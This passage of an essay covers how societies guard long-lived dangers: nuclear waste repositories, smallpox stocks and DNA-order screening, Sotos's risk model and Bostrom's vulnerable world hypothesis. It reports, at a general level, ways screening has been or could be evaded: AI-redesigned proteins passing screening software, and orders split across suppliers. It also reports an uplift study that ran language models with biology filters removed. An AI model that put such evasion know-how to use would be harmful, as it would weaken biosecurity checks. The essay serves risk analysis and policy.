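It also pointed to an unfair comparison between repositories and guarded storage. Engineers who assess a repository for high-level waste have to consider any event with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening within 10,000 years. If oversight of a guarded site has a 1 in 1,000 chance of lapsing each year, it should lapse about ten times in that period. Analysts who leave out such lapses make guarding the waste look safer than it is.

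The US Environmental Protection Agency turned a similar distrust into a rule that applies to the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant in New Mexico, where the government buries plutonium-contaminated waste from weapons production in salt about 650 metres down. The plant has to meet limits on releases for 10,000 years, but its safety calculations may assume that guards, monitoring and other active controls work for only the first 100 years after disposal. After that, they have to include people drilling into the site. The Department of Energy wanted the calculations to assume that markers and archives would deter most drillers for several hundred years more, but the agency refused when it certified the plant in 1998.

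The rule allows the government to guard the site for longer, but not to use a promise of future guards to justify a weaker repository.

Careless work could still make the plant unsafe while it was open, even with the waste buried. In February 2014, fifteen years after the plant received its first waste, a drum burst and released radioactivity because workers at Los Alamos had packed it with the wrong absorbent, an organic cat litter. The plant stopped accepting waste for about three years.

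### Finland's repository

Finland has gone furthest towards burying spent fuel permanently. Its waste company, Posiva, has built a repository called Onkalo beside the Olkiluoto nuclear power station. In October 2026 the government granted Posiva an operating licence, the first in the world for a spent-fuel repository, according to World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026). Posiva cannot begin operating the repository until the nuclear regulator, STUK, has completed a final inspection, and the company has given no starting date.

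Head Topics' *Finlandia* (2026) describes the repository's design. Posiva will seal the fuel in canisters with a cast-iron core and a copper shell five centimetres thick, then lower each into a hole in the bedrock about 430 metres below the surface. Clay around the canister swells when it gets wet and closes any gaps. STUK assessed the repository's safety over periods from 100,000 to a million years. Posiva's chief executive, Ilkka Poikolainen, wants to stop each generation from handing the next a temporary store that needs constant watching.

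Finland will still need a good deal of vigilance for the next century. Posiva plans to bury about 3,300 canisters, at most 60 a year, until the 2120s, and then fill and close the tunnels. Responsibility then passes to the state, so Posiva has to preserve the essential records. It must also reassess the repository's safety within ten years. Xinhua's *Finnish regulator backs operating license for world's 1st spent nuclear fuel repository* (2026) reports that STUK and its outside experts have spent more than 250 person-years on the project since 2000, equivalent to about ten people working full time.

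If Finnish institutions collapsed in 2080, the tunnels would still be open and some of the fuel would still be on the surface. A collapse after the tunnels were closed would matter much less. The plan therefore needs institutions to stay reliable for about a century, roughly as long as the National Research Council thought people could reasonably hope for.

Nobody can test a repository for 100,000 years. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, told reporters that burial still involves "uncertainties", according to Newswav. Posiva's decision to replace the clay in its original design required further study and helped delay the approval. Weinberg pointed to Oklo in Gabon as evidence that rock can hold waste for a very long time. Uranium deposits there formed natural reactors almost two billion years ago, and essentially all their plutonium and many of their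 other products stayed in place without anyone guarding them. He also mentioned cave paintings that had survived for 12,000 years. Both examples are encouraging, but they may overstate how well materials last, because people can only find the deposits and paintings that survived.

Burial makes mistakes harder to correct, because engineers cannot easily inspect or retrieve a canister after sealing the tunnel. It does not remove the need to account for plutonium, and the IAEA intends to keep spent fuel under safeguards after a repository closes. Safeguarding a closed repository should take far less work than guarding a surface store, since a thief would need to dig through hundreds of metres of rock. Satellites could spot the digging, but someone would still have to check the images.

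### Carrying the warning by ritual

Future drillers might also break into a repository by accident. HuffPost Greece reports that Finland chose a site without natural resources instead of relying on warnings, so that nobody would have a reason to mine there. The United States put more thought into warnings, partly because there is oil and gas around its New Mexico site.

In the early 1980s Thomas Sebeok, an American scholar of signs and communication, wrote a report for a government-sponsored group seeking ways to warn people about nuclear waste over 10,000 years. He doubted that any language or symbol would stay intelligible for that long, so he suggested a relay. Each message needed to last only a few generations and would include a plea to renew it in about 250 years. Ten thousand years would take 40 renewals. If each had a 99% chance of success, the whole relay would have a 67% chance.

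Sebeok proposed an "atomic priesthood" to look after the relay. This commission of physicists, radiation doctors, anthropologists, linguists and other experts would choose its own successors and know the truth about the site. Everyone else would learn a legend, repeated in a yearly ritual, that would make them avoid the place out of superstition.

Religious traditions have outlived many governments, and a legend can survive without readers or a working state. But the secrecy is a serious flaw, because people who stop believing in the curse have no other reason to stay away. A legend about a forbidden place could also attract treasure hunters, and outsiders could not tell whether the priests had forgotten the facts or were misusing their authority. The National Research Council instead recommended open records and having many people who could spot an error. Sebeok recognised that future generations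 might not obey.

A warning is more likely to work if it includes the reason. In the Japanese village of Aneyoshi, survivors of the 1933 tsunami put up a stone with an instruction not to build below it. Villagers obeyed, and the 2011 tsunami stopped below their houses. The instruction had lasted 78 years, in a place where people still understood the danger. Elsewhere on the same coast, people had built below similar stones.

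In "The Sanctification of Hiroshima" (*Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, 1985), Weinberg observed that the fortieth anniversary of the bombing had resembled a religious holiday. He hoped that Hiroshima would eventually acquire the force of a biblical event and that this would make the taboo on using nuclear weapons permanent.

This asks less of ritual than Sebeok's plan does. People need to remember only that nobody should use such weapons again, and they can learn the true reason. They do not have to keep track of a place or maintain any technical knowledge. Because the ceremony does not preserve such knowledge, it could not replace the people who guard warheads or check a false alarm. It has also had the help of survivors so far, but the number officially recognised from Hiroshima and Nagasaki fell below 100,000 in 2025, and their average age was about 86.

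## Smallpox after eradication: guarding two stocks while DNA synthesis gets cheaper

For a few decades, guarding against the return of smallpox was a far smaller job than guarding nuclear waste. The disease killed about three in ten people who caught it. Its last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. A year later, a medical photographer, Janet Parker, died of smallpox in Birmingham, England, after the virus almost certainly escaped from a laboratory there. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared smallpox eradicated in 1980. Laboratories then destroyed their samples or handed them over, and by the mid-1980s only two authorised collections of variola, the virus that causes smallpox, remained.

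### Two freezers and a recurring debate

One of the two smallpox stocks is at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta, and the other is at VECTOR, a Russian state laboratory near Novosibirsk. WHO has a mandate to inspect each laboratory every two years, which averages one inspection a year in total, while the IAEA has more than 1,300 nuclear sites to cover. When WHO inspected the Atlanta laboratory in April and May 2026, it found nothing that needed immediate correction but asked for a plan to deal with smaller points.

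The World Health Assembly, where WHO's member countries meet each year, has long debated whether to destroy both stocks. In 1996 it set a 1999 date for destroying them, then postponed it. According to WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019), the Assembly asked for a major review of smallpox research in 2007 and, after the review, reaffirmed in 2011 its earlier decisions to destroy the virus once scientists had finished essential research with it.

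The debate resumed in 2024, when members of WHO's Executive Board asked for regular inspections of the two laboratories, according to *Smallpox eradication*, a briefing by the People's Health Movement. WHO reported in 2025 that governments at the 2024 Assembly noted that variola research had helped against mpox, a related and usually milder disease, and wanted work on vaccines and drugs to continue. Each postponement means that both laboratories must guard their stocks for more years.

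In July 2014, a government scientist clearing out a cold-storage room on the National Institutes of Health campus in Maryland found a box of old samples. Six vials were labeled "variola" and dated from the 1950s. The CDC tested them and found that the virus in two could still grow. This third stock had gone unguarded for more than thirty years because nobody knew about it, and inspectors at the two laboratories holding the known stocks could not have found it.

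### A relative made from ordered DNA

Destroying every vial of smallpox virus would no longer end the danger, because scientists have learned to build viruses from published genetic sequences. In 2002 researchers at Stony Brook, New York, made poliovirus this way, and one of them, Eckard Wimmer, said the work was meant as a warning. Poxviruses still seemed out of reach then, partly because their genomes are much longer.

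In January 2018 the Canadian virologist David Evans and his colleagues reported that they had built horsepox, a close relative of the smallpox virus, from DNA ordered from a company. *Science* magazine had reported in 2017 that the project took about half a year and cost about $100,000. Horsepox isn't a significant human disease, but *A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits of the Synthesis* (DiEuliis and Gronvall, 2018) describes the fear that publishing the work would make it easier to recreate smallpox.

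Tonix, the company behind the project, hoped that horsepox would make a safer smallpox vaccine. The older vaccine had caused heart problems during an American vaccination campaign in 2002 and 2003. *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales* argues that this benefit depended on four assumptions, including the theory that the original smallpox vaccine came from horsepox.

The horsepox work weakened the arguments on both sides of the Assembly's debate. Destroying the stocks would no longer remove the danger for good, and keeping them is less important if scientists could remake the virus when they needed it. The stocks still need guarding, because stealing a vial or letting one leak is easier than building a virus. But those responsible for preventing smallpox's return now also have to consider people who could make the virus without access to the stocks in Atlanta or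 Novosibirsk.

The United States had already made it a crime in 2004 to make variola without permission, with a minimum sentence of 25 years, but it lacked a dependable way to stop someone from trying. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes how the government and DNA companies considered stricter checks on orders in response to the horsepox paper. The White House began a review in 2018, which stalled after a few meetings. It restarted in August 2020 and led to revised but still voluntary guidance in 2023, more than five years after the paper.

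### Fewer immune people, better vaccines

Eradication also removed the protection that vaccination had given the population. The United States stopped routinely vaccinating the public in 1972, and other countries had stopped by the early 1980s, so well over half the people now alive have never had a smallpox vaccine. Immunity has also faded in many of those who were vaccinated. An outbreak would therefore spread much more easily today than in 1970. This part of the danger grows even if nobody gets better at making the virus.

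Smallpox vaccination also protects against mpox, so mpox cases give a partial view of the change. From 2022 to 2024, WHO counted 124,753 confirmed cases in 128 countries, including 272 deaths.

The tools for stopping an outbreak have improved in the meantime. WHO approved one newer vaccine, MVA-BN, for purchase by international agencies in September 2024 and listed another, LC16, for emergency use a month later. Russia has developed a vaccine of its own. Regulators have also approved two antiviral drugs for smallpox, although resistance to one of them, tecovirimat, has already appeared in a few mpox patients who needed long treatment.

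As with measles, though, a vaccine protects only the people who receive it. In late 2024 the Democratic Republic of the Congo was still reporting around 2,000 suspected mpox cases a week, although rich countries had been vaccinating against it since 2022.

### When many people could do it

John Sotos, a physician, developed a simple model of what happens when the power to cause a catastrophe spreads. He wanted to know how long technological civilisations last, partly to explain why astronomers have never heard from one. In his model, $E$ is the number of people or groups able to cause the catastrophe, and $P$ is the probability that any one of them does so in a given year, on purpose or by accident. If they act independently, Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, gives the chance of getting through $y$ years as

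$$(1-P)^{Ey}.$$

The chance of catastrophe in any one year is about $E \times P$, so the cumulative chance reaches 50% after about $0.7/(E\times P)$ years.

Suppose 1,000 people have the ability and each has a 1 in 10 million chance of using it in a given year. The chance of catastrophe is then 0.01% a year, and the cumulative chance reaches 50% after about 7,000 years. Now suppose that the number of capable people doubles every five years, because equipment gets cheaper and instructions get better, while each person's yearly chance of using the ability stays the same.

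| Year | Capable people | Hazard in that year | Survival so far | Risk per person that would keep the hazard at 0.01% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.01% | 100% | 1 in 10 million |
| 10 | 4,000 | 0.04% | 99.8% | 1 in 40 million |
| 25 | 32,000 | 0.3% | 98% | 1 in 320 million |
| 40 | 256,000 | 2.5% | 83% | 1 in 2.6 billion |
| 50 | 1,024,000 | 10% | 48% | 1 in 10 billion |

After 50 years, the hazard is about 10% a year and the cumulative chance of catastrophe has reached 50%, which would otherwise have taken 7,000 years. Three-quarters of that risk builds up in the last ten years, so a government looking back from year 25 would see little sign of trouble.

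To keep the hazard constant, the risk per person would have to fall by about 13% a year, or by a factor of about a thousand over the fifty years. As with the monthly laboratory visits, keeping the rules equally strict would not be enough. Sotos leaves open whether anything short of perfect surveillance of everyone with the ability could reduce $P$ to zero.

Nobody knows either number, so the model is most useful for showing how they combine. To get a sense of $E$, Sotos counted the scientists who published papers involving genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. He found about 1.5 million, almost 180,000 of whom were named on five or more papers. He concedes that far fewer engineer organisms. If 10,000 people had the ability, with the same 1 in 10 million risk each, the chance of catastrophe would reach 1% in ten years.

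The limited evidence about $P$ is not entirely reassuring. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo tried to spread anthrax in Tokyo in 1993 but lacked the ability to make anyone ill. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five Americans. The FBI blamed a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, who died before any trial. If the FBI was right, an expert who had passed official vetting still misused anthrax.

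Sotos also assumes that everyone is equally dangerous. Most of the risk probably comes from a few people, so the total depends on who gains the ability as well as how many do. The early experts had spent years in laboratories among colleagues who knew them. If the technology becomes easy enough to use alone, later users may be harder to vet, and the average risk per user could rise when it needs to fall.

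His model also assumes that every attempt succeeds and ends civilisation. Smallpox probably wouldn't end civilisation, because we have vaccines and experience eradicating it. For smallpox, the table better describes attempts that start a large epidemic.

### Checking the orders

Companies that make DNA to order are well placed to limit how many people can recreate smallpox, because they can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who is buying. American companies began doing this voluntarily in the early 2000s. The weakness of voluntary screening became public in 2006, when a *Guardian* reporter had a harmless fragment of the variola genome delivered to a house in London.

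In December 2006, a US government advisory board recommended requiring federally funded scientists to buy synthetic DNA from companies that screen their orders. The United States issued voluntary guidance in 2010 and 2023, and a funding requirement that an executive order cancelled in 2025, as Epstein and colleagues recount. On 5 November 2026, almost twenty years after the board's recommendation, it announced a rule that puts the recommendation into effect.

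The new U.S. policy on DNA screening takes full effect in October 2027. NTI, a group that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, describes the rules in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Scientists with federal life-science funding may buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers, which must verify their customers, check every order of 50 or more DNA letters, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, will test the checking systems. Newly sold machines that print DNA inside a laboratory must refuse any job that an approved system has not cleared. A scientist who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

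This is stricter than the 2010 guidance, which asked companies to catch dangerous stretches of 200 letters or more. But privately funded laboratories and individuals don't have to comply. Suppliers that serve both federally and privately funded customers may check everyone, but nothing requires them to. NIST's work also depends on available funding, and a later president can change the policy.

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports three specialists' views on the new US rules for synthetic DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford considers the move from voluntary to verified checks real progress. Kevin Esvelt of MIT worries that a buyer could get round the limit by using short pieces from several suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that the rules apply only within the United States and don't cover the printing machines laboratories already own, and that there are other ways to alter a pathogen.

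There is no good measure of how much of the world's DNA trade these checks cover. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members agree to a common standard, has long claimed that they hold about 80% of world capacity for making gene-length DNA. This is the industry's own rough estimate, and members' share of dangerous orders could be lower, because a malicious buyer would look for a company outside the consortium.

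Competition makes voluntary checks fragile, since a supplier that skips them may win the order. Jason Gammack, who runs a DNA company, calls the present arrangement "largely an honor system" (Gammack, in *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*). Falling prices add to the pressure. If expert review of suspicious orders costs a company an average of one cent per letter of DNA sold, it takes 1% of revenue at a price of $1 a letter and 10% at ten cents. Epstein and colleagues described this problem as early as 2009, when companies argued over whether to replace human reviewers with a faster and less thorough automatic check.

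A law could put every supplier under the same rule. Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill in January 2026 that would have the Commerce Department require all gene-synthesis companies to check their orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reports that in June the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined DNA manufacturers in calling for such a law. Congress has not passed one. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand have their own efforts, and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt American standards to sell to American customers.

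Even a complete law would need continual work, because screening software that isn't updated gives less protection each year as design tools improve. In October 2025 researchers showed in computer tests that proteins redesigned by AI could get past the screening programs that companies used. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* reports that the screening companies shipped fixes before the study appeared, and argues that somebody has to keep paying for such updates.

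### Can a chatbot replace laboratory training?

Checks on DNA matter less if few people could use it. The skill needed to work with living cells has been a serious barrier, and one worry is that AI models could teach it. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that stand in for the steps of building a virus, using a harmless virus. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions.

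Four of the 77 people with AI finished the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance ($P = 0.759$).

The trial had only nine successes, too few to reliably detect even a doubling of the success rate, so the result doesn't show that AI made no difference. People with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks and got further through most of the intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned beforehand and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have lowered the chance of success somewhat or raised it substantially.

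If AI multiplied the number of capable people by 1.4, that would equal about two and a half years of growth in the example where their number doubles every five years. The trial can't establish such a figure, because it measured success on single practice tasks, not the ability to cause an epidemic.

The reason for the failures affects what to expect from newer models. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that they needed to see how to do the physical work. But a later analysis of the transcripts by RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that the models also often gave incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. Better models could correct wrong advice much sooner than they could make up for a lack of practice. The trial used models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about those available at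 the end of 2026.

### If defence improves faster

Sotos's $E$ allows a more hopeful outcome because it counts only people whose attack would still work. A good defence therefore reduces $E$ without anyone having to find or watch those people. If enough of a population were immune to smallpox, a person who could make only smallpox would no longer count. Gronvall considers DNA checks necessary but wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help against natural epidemics too.

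Combining defences reduces the share of people who need immunity. If each person with smallpox infects five others in a population without immunity, immunity in 80% of people is enough to stop the spread, because only one of the five would then catch it. If other measures halve transmission, 60% is enough. These could include finding cases early, isolating them, and cleaning indoor air with filters or ultraviolet light. Air cleaning would help less against smallpox than against some other diseases, since smallpox spreads mostly through close contact. But it also works on airborne pathogens that nobody has identified yet, whereas a vaccine usually has to match its target.

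The same example shows how fast defences would have to improve. Suppose again that the hazard starts at 0.01% a year and the number of capable people doubles every five years, but that the doubling stops after 115 years, when everyone on Earth would be capable. Suppose also that steady work on defence keeps halving the share of attempts that succeed.

| Time to halve the share of attempts that succeed | Hazard after 50 years | Hazard after 100 years | Chance of never suffering the catastrophe |
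| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 years | 0.002% | 0.0003% | 99.7% |
| 6 years | 0.03% | 0.1% | 93% |
| 10 years | 0.3% | 10% | about 1 in 4,000 |

If defences halve the share every four years, the hazard falls from the start. If halving takes six years, the hazard rises slowly for more than a century, then falls because the number of people with the ability can no longer grow. A constant yearly budget would be enough in either case, provided it kept producing the same proportional improvement. If halving takes ten years, catastrophe is almost certain before the defences catch up.

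Nobody has measured which row is closest to the truth. Covid vaccines reached the public about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, far faster than any earlier vaccine, but more than a million people had died by then. Sotos doubts that defence will keep up. An attacker can choose among many pathogens, and each may need a different remedy. Defenders also have to detect the outbreak, test the remedy, make perhaps billions of doses and deliver them before the disease spreads too far, and governments have to decide in time to use what they have.

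Those objections apply most strongly to vaccines that scientists begin developing after an attack. Clean air and stocks of protective masks can be in place beforehand and work without anyone recognising the pathogen. Smallpox is easier to defend against than most pathogens, because it causes a visible rash and vaccination can still protect someone in the first few days after exposure. An engineered pathogen might offer neither advantage. All these defences need continued upkeep, since filters clog and masks and vaccines expire.

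## Bostrom's vulnerable world: the case for permanent surveillance

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considers what a society could do about an invention if almost anyone could use it and there were no good defence against it. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it, and Bostrom thinks they have avoided a black one so far through luck rather than careful policy.

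### If anyone could build a bomb

The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. In his "easy nukes" thought experiment, Bostrom supposes that a nuclear bomb needed only a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery, instead of scarce plutonium or uranium.

Szilard would have wanted to keep this secret. But he could hardly persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, which would spread the secret. A government could close every physics department, but the dismissed physicists would wonder what was so dangerous, and some of them would work it out. Scientists abroad would discover it independently. Confiscating glass wouldn't work either, because pieces would lie around for years. Extortionists, nihilists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would destroy many cities. Even if civilisation collapsed, the survivors would remember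 the method, and the danger would return once they could make glass and electricity again.

The danger in this story comes from hundreds of people each destroying a city without coordinating, since no single person could easily destroy civilisation. Bostrom therefore considers both how easy a weapon is to make and how much damage it does. Most cities might well survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one small nuclear bomb. But if the same five could make a pathogen that killed billions, he thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years under present conditions.

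### What makes a world vulnerable

The **vulnerable world hypothesis** holds that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". A world in this condition has weak preventive policing, so states cannot reliably stop a person or small group from doing something that more than 99% of people strongly oppose. It also has weak global governance, so no institution can reliably make countries cooperate when they think their security is at stake. Finally, its people have diverse motives: most care a good deal about money, status and comfort, but a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it.

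Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade. This is much less severe than extinction. In a world of 8 billion people, 15% is 1.2 billion deaths, and the survivors could suffer another such catastrophe. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

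A vulnerability opens when somebody discovers the dangerous method. It closes when people can afford to prevent unacceptable damage, or when technology regresses so far that nobody can use the method any more. If no protective technology is possible and technology does not regress, the world is permanently vulnerable. Under the hypothesis, a society could still avoid catastrophe while the vulnerability remained open if it changed its policing, its governance or people's motives enough.

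### Watching everyone

Bostrom sees little hope in stopping all invention, which would be close to impossible and, if it lasted, a catastrophe of its own. He also expects little from changing people's motives. Suppose nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation, and every factor of ten between one and a million is equally likely. Halving the number of willing attackers then lowers the chance that there are enough of them by only

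$$\frac{\log_{10} 2}{6} \approx 0.05,$$

or 5 percentage points. His own rough figure is a 5% or 10% reduction in risk.

That leaves catching attackers before they act. Bostrom sketches an extreme way to do this, the "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. Computers analyse the video and sound in real time. When something looks suspicious, an officer at a "patriot monitoring station" watches the video and can question the wearer or send police or a drone. People may take off the tag only where other sensors can monitor them. The software blurs intimate body parts, and both people and programs check that the officers don't abuse the system. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names deliberately, to remind readers how a government might use such a system.

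Bostrom calculates that watching everyone in the world would take less than 1% of world output if the cost fell to about $140 per person a year. That figure assumes that prices fall and is not an estimate of the current cost. For 8 billion people, it comes to about $1.1 trillion a year, roughly 7,000 times what the IAEA spent on nuclear safeguards in 2022. He thinks the system might still save money overall by preventing ordinary crime. The $1.1 trillion leaves out the loss of privacy, which also counts as safety effort.

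The system would have to cover every country. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. Even one in a million would be about 8,000 people worldwide. If a country with 1% of the world's population refused to take part, about 80 of them would live outside the system. That is far too many if a single release of a pathogen could cause a catastrophe. By his argument, protection against such a pathogen would therefore require a global authority that could make every state comply. He leaves open whether such surveillance and authority would be desirable overall.

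Surveillance at home also does nothing to restrain governments. In Bostrom's "safe first strike" example, whichever nuclear power attacks first can destroy the other's weapons and escape retaliation, so each has reason to attack out of fear. Bostrom doubts that governments would agree on a remedy in time, because decades of fear during the Cold War produced only limited disarmament. In a note, he acknowledges a more encouraging example, the treaty that protected the ozone layer.

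### One large step or an endless climb?

A reader of Bostrom's paper asked the philosopher William MacAskill about it on an online forum. The reader thought the argument implied that vigilance must increase in every period to keep up as the ability to destroy the world spreads. People in the year 3000 or 30,000 might then still have to live in fear and paranoia to survive.

This reading combines the hypothesis with the "law of mad science" of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of AI. According to BusinessWorld's *The aliens have landed, and we created them* (2023), the law is that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. A forum post, *open problems in the law of mad science*, rightly treats this as a stronger claim than the hypothesis. Bostrom asks what would happen if bombs were cheap and easy to make, whereas the law implies that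 destruction keeps getting easier. The post also lists open questions, such as whether the pace is constant and whether it depends on economic growth.

If we take the law literally, we can at least do a calculation. Suppose that destroying the world now takes an IQ of 160 and that intelligence is the only obstacle. Suppose also that the population stays at 8 billion and that IQ follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. One capable person in a million is willing, each willing person makes one attempt in 50 years, and a single success causes the catastrophe. The last column shows the share of attempts that surveillance could miss while keeping the hazard at 0.1% a year.

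| Years from now | IQ needed | People able to do it | Attempts per year | Share that surveillance can miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 160 | 250,000 | 0.005 | 1 in 5 |
| 15 | 150 | 3.4 million | 0.07 | 1 in 70 |
| 30 | 140 | 31 million | 0.6 | 1 in 600 |
| 60 | 120 | 730 million | 15 | 1 in 15,000 |
| 90 | 100 | 4 billion | 80 | 1 in 80,000 |
| 150 | 60 | almost 8 billion | 160 | 1 in 160,000 |

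Surveillance has to become enormously more reliable over the first century. After that the requirement levels off, because almost everyone is already capable of causing a catastrophe. So even under Yudkowsky's law, the required reliability doesn't keep rising forever unless the danger also grows in some other way. For example, if a weapon that once took a year to build could be built in an afternoon, the police would have much less time to notice.

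Bostrom's paper fits a single large increase in vigilance better than a continual rise. He argues that surveillance and global governance together would stabilise most vulnerabilities, "making it safe to continue scientific and technological development". A society that had both would not need a new institution for each new weapon. Surveillance also has a natural limit, because it cannot cover more people once cameras follow everyone all the time. Spending might fall as cameras and computing got cheaper, without any loosening of the rule that everyone wears a tag.

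Somebody would still have to teach the software what preparing each new weapon looks like, much as companies have to update the programs that check DNA orders. Bostrom concedes that success depends on how long the preparation takes, how visible it is and whether it looks different from innocent activity. A system that had caught every earlier plot might miss a weapon that people could assemble in minutes from kitchen supplies.

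A constant level of surveillance would not make the hazard fall. If it misses 1 attempt in 160,000 once everyone is capable of causing a catastrophe, the hazard stays at 0.1% a year and the chance of avoiding catastrophe for 1,000 years is 37%. Raising that chance to 90% means missing no more than 1 attempt in 1.5 million. To have any chance of lasting forever, the society would have to keep lowering the miss rate or find a protection that removed the vulnerability. Introducing surveillance could therefore hold the hazard down for a long time, but it would not by itself provide what Ord calls existential security.

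### Turnkey totalitarianism

Bostrom spends much less time on the dangers of surveillance than on the case for it, partly, he explains, because the dangers are already well known. Despots could use surveillance to prevent rebellion, and an intolerant majority could use it to leave unconventional people with nowhere to hide. People who believe everything they say is on record might become guarded and bland. A world government would add a single point of failure. If a harmful ideology or interest group captured it, the new rulers might never allow an experiment that could show people a better way to live.

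One compromise would be to build the system in advance and leave most of it switched off. It would take years to build, while a blogger could explain how to misuse a new laboratory result within days of its publication. But a system on standby would still tempt anyone who could switch it on, and Bostrom calls it "turnkey totalitarianism". He suggests designing it to require permission from several independent groups before it can operate. He also argues that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a more dangerous one begun in a panic. He thinks the public would probably support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter after the loss of a few great cities.

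The risk of tyranny could cancel the benefit of surveillance. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 0.5% a year without surveillance and 0.1% with it, but surveillance also creates a 0.2% chance each year that a tyrant takes over the system permanently. Over a century, surveillance would lower the chance of either disaster from 39% to 26%. If the chance of a takeover were 0.5% a year, surveillance would instead raise the total from 39% to 45%. Nobody has good estimates of these numbers. The risk of a takeover is also a state risk, which lasts as long as the system does. Bostrom accepts that such a system might increase the risk of totalitarianism overall, but thinks the protection might be worth it.

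The people watching the screens could become careless too. If the software wrongly flags each wearer once in a million days, officers get about 8,000 false alarms a day. With 160 real attempts a year, that is about 18,000 false alarms per attempt. The crews at Minot stopped looking for live warheads after handling harmless missiles for long enough, and these officers would have even less reason to expect a real attempt. Catching ordinary criminals would give them some practice, but it would also make abuse easier, since a government that already used the cameras against burglars could turn them on protesters. Bostrom's argument supports suppressing only acts that a very large majority strongly condemns, but the cameras would record everything else too.

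### How many people would do it?

Critics of universal surveillance point out that hardly anyone wants to kill on this scale, and that those who do are often isolated or incompetent. Aum Shinrikyo, for instance, failed with anthrax. Bostrom replies that even a tiny fraction of humanity is many people, and that Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda tried to get nuclear and biological weapons. He is right that incompetence offers little protection against a weapon anyone can make. But this does not show that such a weapon is possible, and the record so far is some evidence that mass destruction is harder than it seems.

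The number of willing attackers may also depend on the surveillance. The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, argues that totalitarianism turns some people into would-be destroyers. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. More surveillance could gradually lead to tyranny, which would radicalise more people and make the world more vulnerable. If governments responded with still more surveillance, the policy itself would cause vigilance to keep rising.

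A character in a novel can illustrate this process but can't show how common it is. The size of the effect also depends on how well the surveillance works. With no surveillance and an unknown number of attackers needed, Bostrom's calculation applies in reverse, so doubling the number of willing people adds only about 5 percentage points to the risk. But if one success is enough and the system stops nearly every attempt, doubling the number of attempts roughly doubles the hazard. The radicalisation that Ćirković fears would therefore do the most damage to a system that otherwise worked well.

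### Defences, maps and milder rules

If a vaccine or protective equipment can stop a pathogen, nobody needs to watch the whole population to prevent its use. Bostrom would agree, since a danger that people can contain this way is not a black ball. He recommends **differential technological development**, which means speeding up protective technologies, such as outbreak monitoring and air filters, and slowing down dangerous ones, so that protection comes first or at least soon afterwards. He doesn't consider this a complete answer, because in some fields attackers might keep the advantage even when technology has advanced about as far as it can.

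The main dispute is over how likely that is. If protection arrives late rather than never, surveillance might have to last only a few decades. A temporary system would limit both the years of intrusion and the accumulated risk of tyranny, if the people running it were willing to switch it off.

Ćirković instead wants researchers to map possible technologies and how each leads to others before they are invented, so that governments can steer away from the dangerous branches. He argues that the map wouldn't have to show everything, just as a good car mechanic can find a fault without knowing the full specification of every part. But a map of dangerous inventions would also help anyone looking for one, and Bostrom notes that risk assessment can increase risk by spreading dangerous information.

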